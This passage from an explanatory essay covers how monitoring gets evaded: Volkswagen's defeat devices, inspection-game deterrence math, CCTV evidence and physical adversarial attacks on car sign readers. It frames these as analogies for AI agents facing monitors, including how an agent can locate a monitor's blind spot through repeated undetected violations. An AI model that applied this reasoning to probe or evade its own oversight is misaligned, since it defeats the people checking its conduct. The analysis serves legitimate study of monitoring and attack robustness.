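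EPA has stopped posting the sampling calendar publicly and now gives it to state, local and tribal agencies and others who need it. That should make things harder for a factory manager who used to look up the dates. But local agencies still have to know when to collect the filters, and Zou suspects them of coordinating the response. Random sampling days would be harder to plan around, but Zou points out that the filters take a lot of preparation and that dates drawn up in advance might leak. Automatic monitors that run all the time avoid the problem and are replacing the intermittent ones. By 2023, 20% of fine-particle sites still sampled intermittently, down from 58% in 2014.

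Even continuous monitoring can leave some places unmonitored. The Chinese government installed automated air pollution monitors in stages. In *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found that pollution fell by 3.2% close to the monitors compared with areas farther away. Local officials had concentrated their efforts near the monitors. People living there got cleaner air, but the readings overstated the improvement for everyone else.

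### Cars that passed in the laboratory

To sell a model in the United States, a car company needs a certificate from the EPA that the car meets emissions standards. The tests take place in a laboratory and follow a set procedure, which lets officials compare cars fairly but also makes a test look different from a drive to work.

Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software in certain diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and turned on the full emission controls only during the test. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars met the standards in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides in normal driving. The deception lasted for years, with some of the cars dating back to the 2009 model year.

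It came to light through a study that was not designed to find fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, hired a team at West Virginia University to measure how three diesel cars performed in ordinary American driving. According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*, the team used portable equipment to measure exhaust on set routes in California that covered a range of driving conditions. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the three cars were also tested in the California Air Resources Board's laboratory, so their laboratory and road results could be compared.

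*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, May 2014) reported the measurements. One car's emissions were 15 to 35 times the standard and another's were 5 to 20 times, according to West Virginia University's later summary, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

Even a car that meets the rules may well pollute more on the road than in the laboratory, because real journeys include hills, hard acceleration and bad weather. The gap therefore didn't prove cheating, but it was large enough to need explaining. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that the road results led the two agencies to investigate further, and that Volkswagen admitted what it had done when they demanded an explanation in September 2015. EPA issued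 its formal notice of violation on 18 September, about 16 months after the university's report.

The admission showed that the evasion was intentional, which nobody has shown in the case of the air monitors. Software that behaves differently during a test is also much stronger evidence of intent than a few percent more pollution on certain days, because engineers have to design such software.

The gaps also differed greatly in size. A county trying to look clean has to persuade drivers to stay at home or factories to postpone work, and the average gap was 1.6%. Once Volkswagen had written its software, each car could switch between two ways of running with almost no effort, and the gap was many times the legal limit.

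More testing of the same kind would probably not have exposed Volkswagen's software. EPA spot-checked only a few dozen cars already in use each year, in its own laboratory, and neither these checks nor those required of manufacturers had revealed a problem. Extra sampling did help with the one-day-in-six monitors, because each added day let the regulator see more of the ordinary air. With Volkswagen, regulators needed a measurement that the car would not recognise as a test, and the university's road trips happened to provide one. A week after its notice to the company, EPA told manufacturers that it might require additional testing to look for such software.

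### Truckers' hours and truckers' speed

A monitor can run constantly and measure accurately but still miss much of what its owners care about. US law limits truck drivers' working hours because tired drivers cause crashes. Most may drive no more than 11 hours before a long rest. For decades, drivers recorded their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. In December 2017, the federal government began requiring electronic logging devices, which connect to the engine and record when the truck is moving. Strict enforcement began in April 2018.

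In *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) used federal records of roadside inspections and crashes to study what happened after electronic logs became mandatory. Many large trucking companies already had them, so the mandate mainly affected small firms and drivers who owned their own trucks. The researchers could therefore use the large companies as a comparison group.

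Violations of the working-hours rules fell, as the government had hoped, but speeding violations rose. Crashes did not fall overall, and they appear to have risen among small carriers.

For example, a driver who averages 55 miles an hour needs 12 hours for a 660-mile trip, one hour over the limit. With a paper log, the driver could drive for 12 hours and write down 11. An electronic log would record the extra hour, so the driver has to average 60 miles an hour to arrive within the limit, or stop short and deliver the next day. Drivers who are paid by the mile or have a customer waiting have a good reason to drive faster.

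These drivers really did work shorter hours, so they complied with the limit and were not evading the log. But some of the risk seems to have moved from tiredness, which the device helps to limit, to speed, which it was not meant to control. This is displacement to a different kind of behaviour, and whether it also counts as evasion depends on the purpose of the rule, which was to prevent crashes. The same question arises with a driver who slows down only for a speed camera.

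The finding on speeding is disputed. A data firm reported that truckers were speeding less after the mandate. The academic study relies on inspection records, which contain only the speeding that officers notice and write down, so they can change with enforcement even if driving does not. The firm's data may be closer to actual speeds, but they cover only the trucks in its data set. If those trucks belong mostly to companies that pay for tracking, the data may be a poor guide to self-employed drivers who have just given up paper logs, the group in which the study found more speeding. The study also has the advantage of a comparison group.

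Extra speeding among small carriers is plausible but not firmly established. The crash figures matter more, and they do not depend on how speed is measured. However, 2018 was a boom year for freight, and comparing small carriers with large ones corrects for that only if the boom affected both in the same way, so the rise in crashes is less certain than the fall in hours violations. Still, if the mandate had made the roads much safer, the crash records should have shown some sign of it, and they did not.

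### Why the unmeasured work suffers

Economists had a general account of this problem long before the mandate. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) presents a mathematical model of a worker with several tasks and an employer who can measure some of them better than others. The worker has limited time and attention, so when the reward for one task increases, the worker gives up more by spending effort on the rest.

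Suppose a lift technician works eight hours a day. The employer can count the repairs but can't easily see how carefully the technician checks each one afterwards. On a flat salary, the technician spends six hours on repairs and two on checks, out of professional pride or because there is no reason not to. The employer then introduces a bonus for each repair. Every hour of checking now costs the technician money, so the technician stops checking and completes a third more repairs. The employer sees the increase in repairs but doesn't notice the missing checks until a lift fails.

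Holmström and Milgrom concluded that it can be best to offer no bonus, even for a task that is easy to measure. A technician on a fixed salary makes fewer repairs but still does the checks. The employer could also split the job, so that one technician earns a bonus for repairs and another checks them on a fixed salary. The same reasoning applies to penalties, because a fine for breaking one rule gives people more reason to break another, unenforced rule when doing so helps them follow the first.

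The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the tasks compete for the worker's effort. If careful checks also made the next repair quicker, a bonus for repairs would encourage both. The second is that the worker is willing to do some of the unmeasured task without a reward. A technician who never checked anything on a flat salary would have no checks to give up, so the bonus would do no harm.

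Truckers with a fixed distance to cover meet the first condition, because driving fewer hours means driving faster. They probably meet the second too, because most people would rather not drive a heavy truck dangerously fast. Regulators could also measure speed, or fit trucks with speed limiters. But drivers could still save time by skipping the pre-trip safety check or by tailgating. Each added measure therefore helps only to the extent that the remaining shortcuts are less tempting or less dangerous than the one it removes.

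## How much checking does it take to deter evasion?

Checks cost money, so inspectors who cannot watch everything need to know how many are enough. The usual answer starts from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 essay *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted in 1974), which assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic offences as well as robbery and murder. He thought offenders have the same basic motivation as other people but different costs and benefits.

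### The deterrence condition

Suppose an agent gains *g* from a violation that nobody notices and loses *L* if it gets caught. Checks happen with probability *q*, and a check notices a violation with probability *d*, so the detection probability is *qd*. On average, a violation brings the agent

(1 − *qd*) × *g* − *qd* × *L*,

while complying brings nothing. The agent complies when this sum is zero or less. Rearranging gives the condition for deterrence:

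*qd* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*)

Suppose an agent gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 9 if caught, and every check detects any violation present. Deterrence then requires a detection probability of at least 1/10. An inspector who checks at random on one day in six exceeds that, because *qd* is about 0.17. The agent would lose about 0.67 per violation on average, so it complies every day.

If the inspector comes just as often but on days the agent knows in advance, as with the EPA's published calendar for air monitors, the agent complies on those days because any violation is sure to be caught. On the other five days in six, the detection probability is zero, so the agent gains 1 from each violation and nothing deters it.

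The condition therefore has to hold separately for every time, place and kind of violation that the agent can tell apart. If the detection probability is zero for any one of them, a high average does not help, and neither does a heavier penalty, because the expected penalty is still zero.

Checks that miss violations also weaken deterrence. If the random inspector notices only half of the violations on visit days, the detection probability drops to 0.083 and violating becomes worthwhile again. At one visit every six days, the inspector has to notice at least 60% of those violations to deter this agent.

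### Can heavy penalties replace checks?

According to the formula, larger penalties can make up for fewer checks. With a penalty of 999 instead of 9, one check in a thousand would be enough. Becker saw that this appeals to governments because police and courts are expensive, and longer sentences for the few people convicted look cheap by comparison. If offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would combine almost no enforcement with enormous penalties. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts so harshly while catching so few offenders.

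One difficulty, which Becker mentions, is that judges and juries may refuse to convict when they think the punishment is too severe. Penalties also have a ceiling, because nobody can lose more than they have. A million-pound fine is no worse than a ten-thousand-pound fine for someone who owns ten thousand pounds. (Whether an AI system has anything to lose at all is a question for a later section.)

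People with experience of the courts commonly believe that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In Becker's theory, this is true only of offenders who like taking risks. He cited two analyses of American state data on seven serious crimes, which usually found that crime was more strongly related to conviction rates than to the length of punishment. But these correlations may not reflect deterrence, because a state that undercounts its crimes will appear to have both less crime and a higher conviction rate.

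### When the inspector reacts

So far we have assumed that the inspector does not adapt to the agent's behavior. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, called this assumption the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". Someone deciding whether to go out without an umbrella only has to estimate the chance of rain, but a driver deciding whether to speed has to consider that the police may patrol less if they expect drivers to obey the limit.

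Game theorists study this situation as the *inspection game*. They first applied it to arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

To turn the earlier example into such a game, we also need to give the inspector losses. Suppose the inspector loses 1 for each check and 5 from the damage done by each unnoticed violation. Also assume that a check always catches a violation in time to prevent the damage.

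| | Agent complies | Agent violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector checks | Inspector −1, agent 0 | Inspector −1, agent −9 |
| Inspector stays away | Inspector 0, agent 0 | Inspector −5, agent +1 |

The only stable outcome is a *mixed equilibrium*, in which the inspector checks at random and the agent violates at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. If the inspector always checks, the agent complies and the checks waste money. If the inspector then stops checking, the agent starts violating, which gives the inspector a reason to resume.

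If the inspector checks 10% of the time, the threshold from the deterrence condition, the agent gains nothing by switching between complying and violating. The inspector loses 1 by checking and 5 times the violation rate by staying away, so these losses are equal when the agent violates 20% of the time.

If the penalty rises from 9 to 19, the inspector needs to check only 5% of the time to keep the agent indifferent, half as often as before. But the violation rate stays at 20%, because the inspector's own payoffs haven't changed. In a later article, Tsebelis (1990) concluded that, under a wide range of conditions, more severe penalties have no effect on crime at equilibrium. Lowering the cost of a check does reduce violations in this game. If a check cost 0.5, the violation rate would fall to 10%.

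Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that this result holds only in some cases. One exception is an inspectorate with a fixed budget that keeps checking at the same rate after penalties rise. A heavier penalty then deters evasion, as Becker's calculation suggests.

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, dropped the assumption that both sides calculate how often they should offend or inspect. They simulated groups of citizens and inspectors who copied more successful peers. In very large groups, crime and inspection rose and fell in cycles around the equilibrium. In smaller groups, chance eventually led either all citizens or none to offend. Surprisingly, the crime-free outcome was more likely both with high penalties and with penalties only slightly larger than the gain from crime than with penalties in between.

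When inspectors were very scarce compared with citizens, the size of the penalty no longer mattered. The outcome depended on the initial crime rate, and a low rate led to the worse outcome. Inspectors stopped inspecting because there was too little crime to make it worthwhile, and crime then spread to all the citizens. The all-or-nothing outcomes are partly a result of the model's design, because nobody in it ever tries anything they have not seen someone else do. Still, the simulations show how much the claim that penalties have no effect depends on its assumptions.

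### Announcing the odds and hiding the dates

An inspector can often do much better by choosing a checking rate first, announcing it and sticking to it. In the example, if the inspector commits to checking at random 11% of the time, violating loses the agent money on average, so it complies. Violations fall from 20% to zero, and the inspector's average cost falls from 1 to 0.11. Penalties also become useful again, because a penalty of 19 would let the inspector deter violations by checking just over 5% of the time.

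Avenhaus and colleagues call this *inspector leadership*. The plan is hard to stick to. Once everybody complies, every check finds nothing, and the inspector or whoever pays for the inspections will be tempted to cut them. If the agent expects those cuts, the announcement doesn't deter evasion. Bernhard von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) therefore describes a commitment that uses a roulette wheel or similar device with verifiable odds. The agent knows the odds but not the result of the next spin. The EPA's calendar, by contrast, told everyone in advance when checks would happen.

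Commitment can also help when checks are unreliable. *Putting the Other Side "On Notice" Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* analyses inspections that may miss a violation. If both sides choose their strategies at the same time, none of the three possible equilibria guarantees compliance, but an inspector who announces a strategy first can induce the other side to comply.

Deterrence also depends on the inspector's incentives. In Ishikawa and Fontanari's version of the game, inspectors earn a reward for each offender they catch and lose nothing when a crime goes unnoticed. Inspectors rewarded this way have no reason to deter anyone, because deterrence leaves them with nobody to catch.

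#### What happens when the checks run out

Von Stengel's paper is mainly about inspectors who must spread a limited number of checks over a longer period, and agents who can see each check take place. One of his examples is the theft of nuclear material in stages, where the theft that completes a bomb brings the largest reward. Even von Stengel's committed inspector gets compliance only while checks remain, because after the last one the agent can violate freely until the period ends.

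Suppose an inspector has exactly one check every six days for the earlier agent that gains 1 and loses 9. If the inspector picks the day at random, with equal odds, the agent complies until the check and then violates on every remaining day, for an average of 2.5 violations every six days. Von Stengel's formula gives a better plan, at least where catching a violation ends the game. The inspector should save the check for the last day two times in three, and otherwise choose one of the first five days with equal odds. This lowers the average to one violation every six days.

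Rolling a die each morning and inspecting on a six would work better still. The inspector would make the same number of visits in the long run, but the agent could not use a visit on Monday to predict whether one would come on Tuesday. The agent would face a one-in-six chance of a check every day and would never violate. But the workload would be uneven, with two visits in some weeks and none in others, and an inspectorate with a fixed weekly budget may not be able to manage that.

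### Twenty violations in a row

Even a weak monitor will probably catch an agent that keeps breaking the rules, provided it has an independent chance of detecting each violation. If that chance is 10%, the probability of missing twenty violations in a row is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

Now take a monitor with the same average detection rate but a large blind spot. It never detects half of all kinds of violation, and it detects the rest with probability 0.2. An agent that doesn't know which kinds are which picks one at random and keeps to it. Half the time, it picks a kind the monitor can't detect and is never caught. Otherwise, its chance of escaping twenty checks is 0.8^20, or about 1%. Its overall chance of escaping is about 51%.

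| Violations | Same chance every time | Half invisible, agent picks blindly | Half invisible, agent knows which |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 5 | 59% | 66% | 100% |
| 20 | 12% | 51% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 50% | 100% |

Both monitors would score 10% on a test with one violation of each kind. The difference between them appears only when an agent repeats violations that have worked.

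Raising a monitor's detection probability for the kinds of violation it can already see, the usual way of improving it, may hardly help here. Doubling that probability from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the average across all kinds from 10% to 20%, yet an agent that picks one kind at random and commits it twenty times still escapes detection about half the time. If the owners instead make half of the invisible kinds visible, at the original probability of 0.2, the average rises only to 15%, but the agent's chance of escaping falls to about 26%.

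The agent also learns from each attempt. After ten unnoticed violations of the same kind, it can be about 90% sure that it has found a blind spot. This learning makes it harder to deter than the simple condition suggests. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, its first attempt breaks even on average, because the overall detection probability is 1/10. Each success then makes the next attempt look safer, so it can be worth trying once just to find out whether the violation is detected. The monitor's owners learn much less from the same ten violations, because they see only a lack of alarms, which they would also see if the agent were complying.

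The 12% figure holds only if the monitor's misses are independent. If the monitor overlooks a violation for a reason that persists, such as a badly placed camera or a rule that was never written, repeating the violation doesn't give it a new chance to catch the agent. Repetition also helps only when the harm builds up over many violations and somebody stops the agent after the first one they notice. When a single violation does all the damage, each monitor misses it nine times out of ten.

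### What security cameras have achieved

Cameras that cover only part of a town would achieve very little if blind spots were all that mattered. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 40 years of research on CCTV and pooled 76 evaluations, 34 of them British and 24 American. Each evaluation measured crime before and after the cameras went up and compared it with crime in a control area. Some were randomised trials, but others had weaker designs, in which the areas with cameras may have differed from the control areas from the start.

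The table gives the main results as the College of Policing summarises them in *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*. The college is the professional body for police in England and Wales.

| | Evaluations | Crime compared with control areas |
|---|---|---|
| All evaluations | 76 | 13% lower |
| Car parks | 8 | 37% lower |
| Residential areas | 16 | 12% lower |
| Town and city centres | 33 | No significant difference |
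| Drug crime | 6 | 20% lower |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 14% lower |
| Property crime | 22 | 14% lower |
| Violent crime | 29 | No significant difference |

Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), in *CCTV Toolkit technical report*, use different arithmetic to convert the same overall result to a 10% reduction. The reduction is unlikely to be due to chance under either calculation. But results varied from place to place far more than chance would produce, and three evaluations found significant increases in crime. Cameras can raise recorded crime by revealing offences that would otherwise go unreported.

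The pattern fits the deterrence condition reasonably well. Car parks are small enough for a camera to cover much of one, and a thief needs some time at the car. A town centre has far more places that cameras can't see. Many violent offenders are drunk or angry and probably aren't weighing their chances of being caught. But these explanations are guesses. The College of Policing points out that nobody has tested the mechanisms proposed for CCTV, so some of the reduction in crime may come from police arriving sooner or from people taking more care of their belongings.

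Cameras that someone watched live reduced crime by about 15%, while cameras that only recorded had no significant effect. This would make sense if offenders respond to the chance of someone stepping in. However, Gaffney and colleagues report that no British evaluation looked at cameras that only recorded, and that British results were better in general, so the benefit of live monitoring is hard to separate from other differences between Britain and elsewhere. A 2020 follow-up by the same team, listed by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, found the largest reductions where security staff operated the cameras. It again drew on 76 studies, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

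Cameras installed alongside several other measures, such as better lighting and fencing, were associated with a 34% reduction in crime. Cameras alone had no statistically significant effect, although the estimate only just missed the usual cut-off. The other measures may account for much of the reduction.

The College of Policing gives the review's evidence on crime reduction its top rating, but Gaffney and colleagues rated the review's quality "low" on a standard checklist, partly because it did not assess the risk of bias in each evaluation. The overall reduction is probably real, since it comes from so many places. The figures for particular settings are less certain, especially the 37% reduction in car parks, which comes from just eight studies.

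Gaffney and colleagues also describe an older study of 13 English camera schemes that shows how detecting a crime can fail to bring a response. In many control rooms, staff who saw a crime on screen had no direct line to the police, so they had to dial 999, and their calls got no priority. Staff also thought automatically rotating cameras were easy to avoid.

### Does crime just move elsewhere?

Displacement, such as thieves moving out of a camera's view, mostly doesn't cancel out these gains. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, looked for displacement in 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing a place to make crime there harder or riskier, for example with locks, lighting or cameras. Crime appeared to have moved in 26% of the 574 observations in these evaluations. In 27%, crime also fell in places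 or forms that the measures had not targeted, which criminologists call *diffusion of benefits*.

Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the amount of crime displaced with the amount prevented. On average, the measures prevented more crime than they displaced.

The CCTV review also found little evidence of displacement. Only six of the 50 camera evaluations that looked at neighbouring areas reported any, according to the College of Policing. Displacement was uncommon, too, in a review of 43 studies of crime prevention across larger areas.

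These percentages are rough. Two reviewers independently judged whether each of Guerette and Bowers's observations was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* recommends using the numbers only as a general guide. The 574 observations are not all independent tests, because a single evaluation could supply many of them. Random changes in local crime would also produce about equal amounts of apparent displacement and diffusion, which is close to what the review found.

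The example of the shop with four aisles left out the difficulty of moving elsewhere. A car thief may not know the next neighbourhood, or may have stolen on impulse and have no plan to relocate. Diffusion also suggests that some offenders think the cameras cover more than they do. This deterrence could fade as people learn what the cameras actually cover, and the CCTV evaluations may have missed that because they followed crime for only about 17 months on average.

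Evaluations also detect some kinds of displacement better than others. A burglar who moves two streets away may show up in the figures for the neighbouring area, but one who moves across the city or takes up online fraud probably won't. Most of the figures come from police records, which leave out crimes that neither victims nor police notice. Researchers studying crime rarely have anything comparable to Zou's satellite data.

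The reviews also average over everyone who might have committed a crime in a place, including many people who gave the cameras little thought. They are good evidence that partial monitoring can prevent a modest share of violations in a mixed population, but much weaker evidence about one persistent agent that has found a blind spot and can use it with almost no difficulty, as Volkswagen's engineers could.

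## How well do physical attacks on vision systems work outside the laboratory?

Volkswagen's engineers knew exactly what an emissions test looked like, but people who want to get past a camera usually know much less about it because its maker keeps the software secret. Still, many cameras now depend on machine-learning models, and since 2016 researchers have repeatedly altered real objects so that such models misread or missed them. In most of these demonstrations, the researchers chose the model they attacked. The few tests on commercial products have had much more mixed results.

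### From an image to a label

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour and brightness of each dot, or pixel. A vision model is a neural network that processes these numbers in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by others, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sums to the next layer. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, such as "stop sign" or "lorry", and the model picks the label with the highest score. A *classifier* gives one label to the whole image. A *detector* also marks where each object is, with a confidence score, and usually discards detections that score below a set threshold.

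Developers feed the model labelled images, and software adjusts the model's weights a little each time so that the right label scores higher. They then test the model on images that weren't used in training. A score of 98% on this test would be an average over the kinds of pictures people happened to take, so it wouldn't cover pictures that somebody searched for because the model gets them wrong.

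*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an *adversarial example* as a picture altered so that a model labels it differently but a human does not. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a robin that a well-known model identified with 98% confidence, then misidentified after changes too small for a person to see.

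Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. Suppose a model computes a score by adding half of an image's 10,000 pixel values and subtracting the other half, and each value can change by one unit. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 100, while changes that all push it in the same direction move it by 10,000. Real networks are more complicated, but this is roughly why a model can work despite rain and dirt and still fail on a deliberate change.

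An adversarial example is a blind spot because the model systematically misses it. Unlike the fourth aisle in the shop, it is hard to find from the model's usual performance.

Physical attacks are harder than digital ones because the attacker can change only the object in front of the camera, not the pixels in the image. The object also has to keep misleading the model as the distance, angle and light change. Researchers report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the model makes the intended mistake. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the model. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker has no access to the model's inner workings, and often develops the attack on a different model and relies on it transferring to the target.

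### Spectacles, road signs and people

In 2016 Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues showed that specially made spectacle frames could mislead face-recognition models. In 2018 another team 3D-printed a turtle that a vision model classified as a rifle. In 2019 Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé used a printed image to hide the person carrying it from a detector.

Attacks on road signs attracted the most attention, because a car that misses a stop sign could kill somebody. Attacks usually worked less well against models they had not been built for. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues reported 63.5% success against the model they had targeted and 18.9% against another.

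Both figures come from a comparison in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether published attacks work on ordinary cars. Hardly anyone had checked this before. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) drove a production car past altered speed-limit signs and reported that the signs consistently fooled its sign reader. They called this the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, but they tested only one car.

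### Four cars on a car park roof

Wang and colleagues tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four cars. The cars were 2023 and 2024 models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. One could read only stop signs, two could read only speed limit signs, and one, which they call C2, could read both, so there were five sign-reading functions to attack.

The researchers picked the three published attacks that had already shown some transfer in the physical world, and built a version of each against two research models. Testing these on five functions gave 30 combinations. Each car drove past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. The attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when a driver would have needed it. All the cars read the unaltered signs correctly every time.

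| Attack | Original claim, targeted model | Original claim, other models | Combinations that worked on the four cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, 2018 | 63.5% | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | 60.5% | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues, 2022 | 98.8% | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models. Jia and colleagues had earlier used the attack with the best record successfully on an unnamed model of commercial car, but it performed worst in these tests.

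Each of the two combinations that worked hid the stop sign from C2 on all three runs. The other four set-ups aimed at C2's stop-sign reader never worked, and neither did any of the six aimed at its speed-limit reader. The stop-sign reader was far more vulnerable to the two successful attacks than the research models had been. Wang and colleagues could not look inside the car to find out why, but they suggest that its maker may have tuned the reader to avoid false alarms, or that it ran an older kind of model. They told all four manufacturers what they had found.

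Three runs per combination is very few, since an attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. The combined result is stronger evidence. If the 28 failed combinations worked one time in twenty on average, and the runs were independent, the chance of 84 straight failures would be about 1%. But the runs for each car took place within a few hours in nearly identical light, so they were not fully independent. Nobody tested at normal driving speed, either.

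The team also had to rebuild the attacks, since none of the original researchers had released their code. On research models, the rebuilt attacks worked about as well as the originals or better, so poor copies probably don't explain the failures. The team's estimate that the results cover at least 33.2% of sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023 looks too high, because it counts every car sold by five brands, including one they did not test, and assumes that all of a brand's models use the same system.

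Researchers still report most of their successes on research models. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a typical example, reports a physical success rate of nearly 80% on a model known to the attacker, with weaker transfer to other models.

### A car that remembers the sign

Wang and colleagues think one major reason for the failures is that many cars store signs in memory after detecting them. To test this, they parked each car, displayed a sign in front of it for one to three seconds, and then hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds before driving past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present after a minute, and deleted it only once they had passed its position. Ordinary tracking software, which follows an object from one video frame to the next, usually keeps an object it can no longer detect for three seconds at most.

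Hiding a sign is much harder if the car keeps detected signs in memory, because it then needs to detect the sign only once. Suppose an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time the car scans for it, and the car scans ten times on its way to the junction. If the scans are independent, the probability that the attack hides the sign every time is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

By contrast, a fake sign only has to fool the car once, because the car then stores the nonexistent sign in memory. If a fake has a 10% chance of working at each of ten independent moments, the chance that it works at least once is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

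| Chance of success at each moment | Hiding a sign for ten moments | Faking a sign at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

Independence is a strong assumption here, as it was for the twenty violations in a row. If the sun is behind the sign at one moment, it stays there for most of the approach. In the extreme case where the first moment determines all the rest, an attack with a 90% chance of working at one moment also has a 90% chance of working throughout. The true chance of hiding for the whole approach is therefore probably between 35% and 90%.

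Wang and colleagues did this calculation in more detail, using success rates measured at different distances on research models. The 2018 attack succeeded 57% of the time on average, but it worked every time at some distances and only one time in ten at another. They calculated a 6.6% chance that it would hide the sign for the whole approach. The average success rate of all three attacks fell from 39% to about 13% on six models other than the ones the attacks were built for. For the 2019 method, they calculated a 64% chance that a fake sign would transfer to other models, compared with 12% for hiding a real one.

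But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks and the only car that was fooled has it. Four cars are too few to separate the effect of memory from the effects of their other differences. The calculation still shows that a success rate averaged over single images can be a very poor predictor of what the whole car will do.

Newer tests fit the idea that faking a sign is easier than hiding one. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes driving two commercial cars past fake signs, ten times per scenario. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. The earlier 6.67% result came from different cars and a different attack, so the gap is not a clean comparison of faking with hiding, but it is in the direction the arithmetic predicts.

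A brief success can also be enough against other parts of a car. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) misled two commercial stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing two views of a scene. They could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther from one of the cameras, or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of this triggered emergency braking in a popular self-driving program.

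Attacks that must keep fooling a vision system do not always affect how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier research in which an attack made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the driving system as a whole, which also tracked objects and planned a route. It also cites an attack on lane-keeping that could take a car out of its lane before the driver had time to react, so a good defence in one part of a car evidently does not protect the others.

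### What an attacker needs to know

The attacks may have failed because the cars' makers had kept their software secret. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at RAND, an American research organisation, tried to measure how much secrecy helps. They were advising the US Department of Defense on whether an enemy could hide equipment from the department's image-recognition systems.

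The researchers trained a small classifier on a standard collection of about 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and ships. It labelled 73% of ordinary pictures correctly. They then attacked it five times, each time assuming the attacker knew something different about it.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% | 65 |
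| The training images and the model's design | 10% | 63 |
| The design only | 15% | 58 |
| The training images only | 16% | 57 |
| Neither | 18% | 55 |

Guessing at random among ten labels would be right 10% of the time. The attack was only ten percentage points more effective with complete knowledge of the model than with none, so keeping this model secret gave it little protection. A later section discusses what that means for an AI agent that knows little about its monitor.

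The test probably understates the value of secrecy. Even the least informed attacker trained a stand-in model on pictures similar to the target's, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that this made the two models unusually alike. They repeated the attack after blurring the attacker's training pictures, and accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%. But blurred pictures of the same ten kinds of object are much closer to the target's data than anything an outsider is likely to have for a carmaker's or an army's system. The attacker could also change every pixel of the image directly.

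Two defences weakened the models they were meant to protect. One kept spare models in reserve in case an enemy stole the one in use. This required dividing the training data among the models, which left each one weaker and only 10% to 12% accurate under the uninformed attack. The other defence scrambled images before the model processed them. This made the attacks less effective, whatever the attacker knew, but also made the model about 20% less accurate on ordinary pictures.

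### A Jeep, a drone and a wide desert

The RAND team then drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet, with and without printed patterns meant to confuse three detection models. They designed the patterns with full knowledge of the models to give the attack its best chance.

In digital tests, the patterns cut detection almost to zero. Outdoors, they sometimes stopped a model from locating the Jeep properly, but the effect depended heavily on the drone's height and disappeared above roughly 100 feet. Two of the three models weren't designed for desert scenes, and one often misclassified the Jeep as a building even without an attack. The experiment is therefore rough, and Zhang and colleagues present it mainly as a way to find practical obstacles.

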